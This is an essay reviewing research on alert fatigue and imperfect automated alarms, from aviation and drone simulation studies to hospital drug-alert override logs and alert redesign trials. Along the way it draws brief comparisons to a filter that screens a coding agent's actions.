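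Other experiments point the opposite way. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tabulated the results of a simulated flying experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. The experiment tested two alarms, each right in 60% of cases. One caught every real problem but sounded in 80% of the harmless cases, and students who had it did more than two standard deviations worse than students with no alarm. The other never sounded falsely but missed 80% of the real problems. It had smaller effects, improving one of the two measures of performance and worsening the other.

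The results may disagree because the alarms differed in how often they were right when they sounded (their positive predictive value). The alarm with extra false alarms in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment was right 72% of the time, and the one that did so much damage was right 56% of the time. The filter on a coding agent in the earlier example was right only 8% of the time, and pilots who tolerate a 72% alarm may not tolerate one that is right so rarely.

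A *likelihood alarm* is meant to reduce this problem by indicating how probable the danger is. Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary two-level alarm with a three-level one that gave a milder signal for borderline cases, and found no overall benefit from the extra level. In their first experiment, it sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard. The two-level alarm had a slight advantage in the comparison because, by their calculation, it was better at telling conflicts from safe passes. They cite an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, with likelihood alarms helping people respond when the other task was hard. Another experiment they cite, by St. John and Manes, found better accuracy in a visual search with no second task. Schuler found that people with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only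 slightly faster than people without it.

The wording of such information may matter more than its presence. Schuler describes a 1998 experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out how likely it was that a positive test result meant disease. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when they got the background facts as probabilities, and in 46% when they got the same facts as counts of people, with no extra training. The experiment did not test whether physicians would do as well while busy with something else.

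### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how accurate an aid has to be before it is better than no aid. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people using an imperfect aid and people working without one. Each comparison scored +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, though a few scored +2 or −2. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

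Researchers still repeat the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, puts the critical range at 70–75% reliability. But Rein and colleagues had already shown that the figure was uncertain. They replaced the scores with the measured size of each effect, dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others. Their 34 comparisons, from 12 studies, gave a crossing point of 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped.

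All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two flight simulation studies by the same research group. Without those studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. In a visual search experiment, an aid that was right only 67% of the time greatly improved performance. In all nine comparisons, the aid was for a task other than the participant's main one. An inaccurate aid may therefore be most harmful to people who are busy with something more urgent, as supervisors often are.

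Another problem with using reliability as a pass mark is that it counts every harmless case an aid correctly ignores as a success. The filter on the coding agent was 90% reliable, well above the threshold, despite all its false alarms. A filter that never flagged anything would have been 99% reliable, because only 1% of the agent's actions were harmful.

When Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, its measured reliability depended on whether they counted the large set of aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored. Counting them put its reliability above their confidence interval, and leaving them out put it below. They looked for a threshold in positive predictive value instead, but found no dependable relationship between that measure and how much an aid helps. A firm choosing an alarm would therefore have to test it on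 the actual job.

### From informing to deciding

Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as having a higher *degree of automation* if it took on later steps in this sequence or did more of the work within a step. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees, and calculated correlations to measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell as the degree increased. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

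| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but made recovery from breakdowns worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. The effect on reported workload was less consistent than the improvement in routine performance. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed about the same in four and rose in two. The evidence on cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found partly automated driving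 about as demanding as driving by hand.

The trade-off looked sharpest when a system went from analysing the situation to choosing an action. Across the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. A system that recommends a treatment has already chosen an action, even if a physician makes the final decision, so some advisory tools fall on the same side of the boundary as autonomous agents. In the prescription example, a tool that displayed the patient's blood tests and the reasons for concern would only analyse the situation, while a tool that recommended refusing the renewal would choose an action. The recommendation would probably save the physician more thought, but some of that thought would have prepared her for a mistake by the tool.

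However, the figure of −0.90 is based on little data. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The correlations also measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so a small loss at every step would give the same correlation as a large one.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from simpler tasks can predict performance in any reasonably complex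 system, because such systems differ in kind from simple ones.

If the trade-off is real, better displays might lessen it. NASA teaching slides recommend transparent displays, which help people understand the situation, to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display made a difference in their 18 experiments, but that was too few to rule out an effect.

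### One operator, several drones

Experiments with several machines test whether automation lets one person do more. In Olsen and Wood's maze experiment, people kept more than three times as many robots active once the robots could find their own way around obstacles. The robots took over part of the driving, but participants still directed the search.

Automating more of the decisions has not produced such clear gains. The 2014 meta-analysis included two experiments on drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) found that more automation made no significant difference to performance or situation awareness among operators with several drones. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) found that people planning drone routes performed worse with more automation. Two experiments are too few to show that automated decisions don't help, but they suggest that the gain from robots that steer themselves may not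 extend to other kinds of automation.

In a 2006 drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens that Rein and colleagues include, making alerts more accurate removed much of the harm they did, but operators still did no better than they did without alerts. Alerts that were right 64% of the time left operators between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations worse off than having no alerts. When alerts were right 80% of the time, the loss was 0.33 standard deviations on one measure and almost nothing on the other.

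### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together at work. Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks and found that people noticed failures again. A hospital can't send away a physician's other patients to find out whether they made her miss an alert.

This control makes the work unlike most jobs. All but four of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues analysed used students, and only three used experts. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment earned $9 an hour, and a missed conflict hurt nobody. Skilled staff may know which cases deserve a second look, and fear of killing a patient may keep them checking when a student would stop.

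Real problems are also much more common in the laboratory than in ordinary work. In one condition of that experiment, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on course for a conflict, all within about 14 minutes. The reviewer of the coding agent would see four harmful actions among 400 in a day. People who meet a failure every few minutes are constantly reminded to check, so in this respect experiments could understate complacency in ordinary work. It is hard to say whether the experience and motives of real staff would offset this.

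A session of an hour or two also cannot show what happens to skills over years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

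## What hospital records show about alert fatigue

Hospital software logs most alerts and the responses to them, so researchers can study how qualified staff handle alerts over years of ordinary work. The alerts typically come from fixed rules rather than AI, but they take up attention in the same way as AI advice.

### From rule to override

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how allergy alerts work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. The software compares each drug a physician orders with the patient's list of allergies. It raises an alert if the ordered drug is on the list or belongs to the same class as a listed drug, as codeine and morphine do. It also raises one if its database puts the two drugs in the same broader allergy group, as it does with furosemide, a diuretic,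 and Bactrim, an antibiotic. A window then halts the order, and the physician can either agree with the alert or override it and pick a reason from a menu.

In 2023 the system produced 101,492 allergy alerts, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. They accepted 1,074, or about three a day in a hospital with 1,306 beds. Fewer than 10% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy went on the list. The hospital's records therefore often contained evidence that the patient could take the drug safely, although a past dose does not prove they tolerated it.

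The reasons prescribers chose from the menu are weak evidence of what they were thinking. The most common reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", followed by "Chart Review: No action" at 29%. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

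The Alabama hospital's 98.9% override rate for allergy alerts is slightly above the range of 44% to 97% that an earlier review found. Clinicians override interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together, only a little less often. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. HarmoniMD, a hospital software company, cites a 2025 analysis of one academic medical centre where clinicians overrode 93.5% of 196,225 alerts of all kinds in 2023. It gives the same 98.9% for allergy alerts, so the centre may be the Alabama hospital.

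To find out how many overrides are mistakes, researchers usually ask pharmacists or physicians to check a sample against patients' charts and treatment guidelines. In the studies that O'Sullivan and her colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that the share depends on the type of alert. Across 23 studies, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides.

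Two studies of outpatient drug interaction alerts, both covering 2009 to 2011, show that an override rate alone can't tell us how many overrides were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Nanji and colleagues also found a 60% override rate, but their reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate, according to Poly and colleagues' table. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, so the gap probably comes from different criteria or samples.

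The sample in the primary care study came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, but even their overrides were appropriate about two-thirds of the time. Of the inappropriate overrides, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a reaction to too much serotonin.

Overrides of drug allergy alerts look much safer. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and colleagues, 2016) found that prescribers overrode about four in five alerts. Reviewers judged 96.5% of the sampled inpatient overrides and 94% of the sampled outpatient overrides to be appropriate.

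Physicians are right to override many alerts because few point to a real problem. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. That is close to the 8% in the earlier example of a filter on a coding agent. The researchers deliberately chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher.

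### A few seconds per alert

Clinicians spend very little time on most alerts. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) used time stamps to measure how long pop-up alerts stayed open at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Over 17 months, 3,796 physicians and other prescribers saw about 1.2 million alerts. The median alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds in hospitals and 3.6 seconds in outpatient clinics. The median prescriber saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total.

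The burden was heaviest for the 5% of prescribers with the most alerts, who averaged 169 a month and spent a total of 13 minutes on them. Over 20 working days, that is about eight alerts and 39 seconds a day. These totals are too low because they exclude alerts about drug interactions and duplicate drugs, which the software could not time.

Some clinicians see far more alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), the median clinician at the New York primary care clinics studied received 3.2 reminders and 0.7 drug alerts per visit. At those rates, a clinician who saw 20 patients in a day would get 78 alerts. Closing them would take just under five minutes at 3.6 seconds each, the outpatient median at Duke. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* reports that 73 pharmacists in one health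 system overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024, or about 20 each per working day.

Five minutes a day is a small saving compared with the risks of letting software decide alone. But the logs measure how much attention clinicians gave the alerts, which may be much less than a sound decision needs. The clinician with 78 alerts would need 39 minutes to consider each one for 30 seconds. The logs also leave out the time spent returning to the interrupted task. If that took 15 seconds per alert, it would add about 20 minutes. The Duke researchers similarly concluded that alert fatigue has more to do with interruptions than with time spent on the alerts.

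Clinicians can dismiss an alert quickly out of reflex or expert judgement. When Duke introduced an alert for uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians at first spent a median of 10 seconds on it. By the third month the median had fallen to 6 seconds, where it stayed. They may have learned to read the alert faster or stopped reading part of it. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the others, which suggests that clinicians do not treat all alerts alike. But some safety alerts also took longer because the clinician had to type a reply or change an order.

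### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is *overload*, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is *desensitisation*, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Overload would be a reason to send fewer useless alerts, while desensitisation would be a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look.

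The study used records from 112 clinicians between January 2010 and June 2013. They covered about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. If overload explained alert fatigue, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complicated patients or more alerts to sort through. If desensitisation explained it, they would often accept a new alert at first and then increasingly ignore it.

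For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders.

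A 30% drop is large enough that adding a reminder could reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, an average of 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder reduces the acceptance rate to 14%, the average falls to 0.56. This assumes that the extra reminder causes the drop, which a comparison between clinicians cannot prove.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, which was for flu vaccination in older patients. Acceptance probably fell because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The data therefore fit overload better than desensitisation, although the overload seemed to come from too many alerts and repeats rather than too many patients.

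Six reminders are not many, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year. They may have become desensitised to pop-ups in general long before the new ones arrived. In an earlier experiment by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Repeated alerts are also hard to interpret. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Fatigue could explain this, but a clinician who has already considered a warning about a patient may have no reason to reconsider it. If most repeats are useless, Turan's model of oversight leaves out an important factor, because his simulated reviewer becomes less reliable with each extra review whether or not the case was worth reviewing. In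 the New York clinics, the quality of the alerts seemed to matter as well as the quantity.

### Measuring fatigue

Researchers who study alert fatigue seldom say how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

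Overriding a useless alert is good judgement, so an override rate can't measure fatigue. Someone who rarely overrides alerts may also be deferring to the software. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts. The researchers suggest that they may follow guidelines more closely, or rely on the software more because they have less training in pharmacology. The override rates alone can't show which group made better decisions.

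Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. A fatigued clinician would dismiss all types at a similar rate, so the most important type would have the most inappropriate overrides. Nanji and colleagues found that drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues think the prescribers may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, making the danger clearer might help more than sending fewer alerts.

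The Alabama records look more like fatigue by this test. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before, and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of earlier use. Physicians who weighed each patient's history would probably have overridden fewer alerts for drugs that were new to the patient. Masud and colleagues accept that habit might explain many of the overrides. But the rates would also be nearly uniform if almost every alert was useless, and some patients with no record of the drug may have taken it at another hospital.

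Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. An appropriate response can mean following a real warning or dismissing a useless one. This is a clear improvement on the override rate, but it could miss serious fatigue when most alerts are false. Suppose a physician gets 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are real:

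| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts followed, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Useless alerts dismissed, out of 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Override rate | 86% | 96% |
| Appropriate responses | 94% | 94% |

The physician now misses six real problems a month instead of one, but the rate of appropriate responses hasn't changed, because the physician handles useless alerts better. To see the decline, researchers would have to track responses to real alerts separately. They would also need a baseline from before fatigue set in, which may be hard to get in a hospital that has used alerts for years. Ray and colleagues say their measure still needs testing.

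### What clinicians say

Interviews help explain why an alert that takes three seconds to close can still be a burden. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) combines nine studies of general practitioners in Europe and Australia. One GP compared a pop-up to somebody bursting into the room during a consultation. Another avoided decision aids because using them meant losing eye contact with the patient.

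Acting on an alert can take much longer than reading it. One GP described having six or seven reminders, working through three or four, and then reaching one about anticoagulation (treatment to prevent blood clots). Dealing with it would have added 5 or 10 minutes to the consultation, so the GP left it. A log might show a quick dismissal, but the GP had understood the reminder and lacked the time to act on it, which a shorter or clearer message would not have changed.

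The GPs also valued some alerts, which saved them attention. One liked being reminded of the two or three checks, out of 17, that they had missed for a patient with diabetes. Another said that even an alert they dismissed at once made them think for a moment. A third could relax a little because reminders meant they no longer had to remember everything.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one staff member wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much time keeping track of them. When opening a chart for another reason, the same person dismissed prompts to update the patient's resuscitation status. Another participant felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

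### What the logs leave out

Logs can show how many alerts clinicians receive, how long they keep them open and how often they override them. They can also reveal alerts that are probably useless, such as a warning about a drug the patient takes every month. To find out whether an override was a mistake, researchers have to review the patient's chart, and to find out whether it hurt anyone, they have to follow the patient. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Masud and colleagues cite a study of intensive care in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold higher risk of harm from drugs, but sicker patients may both trigger more difficult alerts and suffer more harm.

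Logs also leave out some of the alerts' successes. One GP in the primary care review had seen certain warnings often enough to learn them by heart. If a doctor remembers a warning and stops prescribing the dangerous combination, the alert no longer appears and nothing is logged. A larger share of the remaining alerts will then be ones the doctor has good reason to ignore, so the override rate may rise even as prescribing gets safer.

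A useful system can therefore have a high override rate. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them reported that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies were weak, and more than half only compared prescribing before and after a change. A smaller majority of the randomised trials, eight of 13, found a benefit.

Even at the Alabama hospital, the few accepted alerts could justify the rest. If each of the 101,492 alerts took three seconds, together they used about 85 hours of prescribers' time in 2023. If one in 20 of the 1,074 accepted alerts prevented a serious reaction, the system protected about 54 patients, which would easily justify those hours. But the hospital's logs would look the same if prescribers would have caught those problems anyway, in which case the system achieved nothing and may have taught them to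 ignore warnings that mattered.

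## What happened when alerts were redesigned

Hospitals have tried to fix their alerts by sending fewer of them and by making each one quicker to judge. Switching an alert off always saves time, even if the alert was useful. Making it clearer may save less time, but the clinician still gets the warning.

### A better window for the same advice

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Colorado that compared two pop-up alerts. Both advised primary care clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker to patients with a common form of heart failure. One was the standard alert from the vendor of the clinics' record software. The researchers designed the other with clinicians and patients, and tested it on clinicians before release. They randomly assigned 28 clinics to one alert or the other.

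The vendor's alert showed the latest measurement of heart function and opened a separate screen of possible orders. The redesigned one also showed recent blood pressure and heart rate readings, listed the values that called for caution, and let the clinician prepare the prescription without leaving the window. The redesigned alert changed prescribing for 15 of 61 patients, compared with none of 26 for the vendor's. The researchers stopped the trial early.

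Clinicians also "adopted" 62% of the redesigned alerts and 29% of the vendor's, but adoption meant doing anything other than dismissing the alert outright, and the redesigned alert had no dismiss button. The easiest way to close it was to accept it, which prepared an order for a beta-blocker. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident, and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, though neither patient collected them. The statistical tests treated alerts as independent even though the trial randomised whole clinics, so the results are less certain than they look.

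The redesigned alert appeared more often than the vendor's (106 times against 59), so fewer alerts can't explain the gain. The redesigned alert still led to no new prescription 86% of the time. Trinkley and her colleagues note that this kind of design takes a lot of resources, so hospitals often settle for the vendor's version.

### Ranking alerts by severity

*Tiering* means presenting alerts differently according to how serious they are. An alert about a dangerous drug combination might block the order, while one about a minor interaction might only add a line of text to the screen. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospital alerts with and without tiers. Physicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings with tiers and 34% without, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the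 Drug Utilization Review*.

A rate of 100% suggests that the software left physicians no way to refuse. Such a *hard stop* takes little attention because it removes the decision, but it can be wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a randomised trial of a near-hard stop designed to keep physicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it or led physicians to stop warfarin inadvertently.

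Tiering seems less effective when physicians can override the alerts. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles and excluded hard stops. Tiering alerts, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring reasons for overrides did not clearly raise acceptance. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways, but the comparison included only 22 studies, seven of which used an alternative to pop-ups. The only alternative that seemed to help was sending alerts to pharmacists.

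The way researchers count acceptance can affect the reported rate as much as the alert's design does. Some count only clicks inside the alert window, while others also count later changes to the prescription. One study that Hussain and colleagues cite found 18% acceptance by the first method and 47% by the second. The second method can credit the alert with corrections the physician would have made anyway. Some studies also count a promise to monitor the patient as acceptance, although one check of patients' charts found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases.

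Making alerts less intrusive has a drawback too. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much less to alerts that did not interrupt them than to alerts that did. Postponing an interruptive alert saved no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back.

### Switching alerts off

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The last row of this table follows from the others:

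| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders that raised an alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Of those, orders cancelled in response | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Number of orders cancelled | about 3,280 | about 2,910 |

The acceptance rate rose by about 40%, but the number of cancelled orders fell by about 370. About 22,600 fewer orders raised an alert, or 61 for each cancellation lost. If each alert took 2.4 seconds to close, the hospital median at Duke, and 15 seconds to recover from, the hospital saved about 18 minutes of staff time per lost cancellation. It is unclear whether the time saved justified the lost cancellations, because the study did not measure harm to patients and its data could not show whether staff later re-entered the orders they had cancelled.

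The hospital had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to the remaining alerts. When an order raised only one alert, staff accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and they accepted fewer allergy warnings (17.9%, down from 21.4%). These results count against the overload explanation that Ancker and colleagues' data favoured, at least for a cut of this size. Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but perhaps only because the less serious ones had been removed.

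A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives better evidence for switching alerts off. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. All the units switched, one after another in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the new system reduced the number of high-risk combinations given per 1,000 doses by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

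This result is more informative than an acceptance rate because it measures what patients received. *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2024) reports that the units also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination. But the 12% is not purely the effect of removing bad alerts, because four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before. In those units, the trial compared selective alerts with no alerts. The 12% also doesn't count any harm from the combinations that the new system ignored.

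Even after such adjustments significantly reduced the number of interaction alerts, physicians overrode 90% of those that remained (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%), according to a 2024 meta-analysis of 16 articles. The adjustments may still have helped. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 alerts and physicians follow 20 of them, an override rate of 98%. If the hospital removes 800 useless alerts and physicians still follow the same 20, the override rate is 90%. The hospital has removed 80% of the interruptions without losing any accepted advice. But physicians still override nine in ten of the remaining alerts, so there may be many more to remove.

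### Vanderbilt's "Clickbusters"

Deciding which alerts to remove takes staff time. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned the job into a contest. Volunteers picked an alert, looked at how often it appeared and what users wrote when they overrode it, checked the medical evidence, and then fixed the alert or proposed turning it off. They earned points for each step, and the winners received gift cards and a golden computer mouse.

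Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week. In two rounds in 2020, 24 participants reviewed 84 of them, changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 unchanged. These changes cut appearances by about 71,000 a week, or 15%. A single unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for almost 41,000 of those. Without it, the reduction would have been about 6%. The second round had more participants and covered more alerts but removed fewer than half as many appearances, perhaps because the first had already made the easiest reductions.

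Some of the changes made information quicker to use and less intrusive. One participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker next to the reading in the patient's chart. A physician already looking at the reading can take in the marker without stopping, though she can also miss it. McCoy and colleagues report how much less often alerts appeared, but not whether clinicians missed more problems or patients did better.

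The organisers spent about 120 hours on training material and data, and participants spent from 2 to more than 20 hours each. If participants averaged 10 hours, the programme took about 360 hours in total. Only 9% of Vanderbilt's alerts were pop-ups. If the same was true of the alerts removed, clinicians had about 6,300 fewer pop-ups to close each week. Whether that justifies the programme depends heavily on how much interruptions disrupt people. At 2.4 seconds per pop-up, clinicians save about 4 hours a week, and the programme would take more than a year and a half to save 360 hours. If they also need 15 seconds to recover from each interruption, they save about 30 hours a week, and the programme would take 12 weeks.

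Other hospitals can avoid some of this work by copying the results. The Dutch researchers published lists of high-risk and low-risk combinations for other intensive care units to use, and one of the researchers, Tinka Bakker, called such changes "low-hanging fruit" (Medical Xpress, 2024). Vanderbilt also shared its training material.

### Using what the record already contains

Many false alarms occur because the alert system doesn't use information the hospital already has on file. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88% of them. Half of all the alerts were for one pairing, two kinds of blood thinner. Some false alarms flagged drugs that the patient took too far apart for the interaction to matter. Others ignored test results, such as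 the heart tracing that would show whether a patient was at risk from drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

Correcting such faults could save attention without anyone having to accept more risk. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) describes how University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, tried adjusting the time window for each drug interaction. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021), Chou, Boyce and colleagues set out to build alerts that take the patient's circumstances into account. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which rules of this kind reduced the number of alerts and raised the share that were relevant.

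Filtering on context can also involve a judgement about risk. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports a median of 74 alerts per patient per day from unfiltered sensors. Removing faulty readings cut this only to 67. Ignoring abnormal readings that were too mild or too brief cut it to 5. Most of the reduction therefore came from deciding which real changes a nurse could safely miss. Even at 5 alerts per patient, a nurse with 20 patients would get about 100 a day.

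### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also have pharmacists read the alerts and contact the physician only when something needs to change. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* followed a pharmacy team that did this. The software produced 4,564 alerts over about 22 months, and 3,612 of them were technically valid. Pharmacists advised physicians about 1,070 of these, and physicians accepted the advice in 699 cases, or 65%.

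The redesign spared the physicians more than three-quarters of the alerts. But the pharmacists still had to consider 3,612 of them, so staff looked at an alert or a piece of advice about 4,700 times in all, slightly more than if every alert had gone to a physician. The gain comes from giving the work to people who know more about drugs and are not in the middle of seeing a patient. This reduces the attention cost only if pharmacists judge the alerts faster or their time is cheaper.

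The acceptance rate is also high partly because pharmacists pass on only the advice they think is worth giving. Hussain and colleagues suggest that politeness may also help, because a colleague's phone call is easier to take than an alert in red capitals. *Physicians' acceptance of pharmacists' interventions in daily hospital practice* reports that physicians accepted 71% of pharmacists' interventions and recommends having pharmacists check alerts centrally.

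*Clinical decision support system supported interventions in hospitalized older patients* tracked the 20 most common alerts and found that, for most of them, physicians resolved about as many without a pharmacist's intervention as with one. For alerts about potassium levels, they resolved 74% by the second day with an intervention and 69% without. Interventions made a bigger difference for a few alerts. For example, when patients with poor kidney function were taking the antibiotic meropenem, physicians resolved 32% of alerts with an intervention and 9% without.

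Having pharmacists double-check overrides takes even more work per correction. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 severe alerts, pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. The pharmacists therefore reviewed about 40 overrides for each accepted change.

### Filters that learn

Machine learning could make alerts more selective than fixed rules can. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of such systems in hospitals. Only two of the systems were in use, and nobody had tested any of the ten on data from another hospital. The positive predictive value of their alerts ranged from 9% to 100%.

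Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a commercial system called MedAware to flag unusual prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more relevant and caused more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions.

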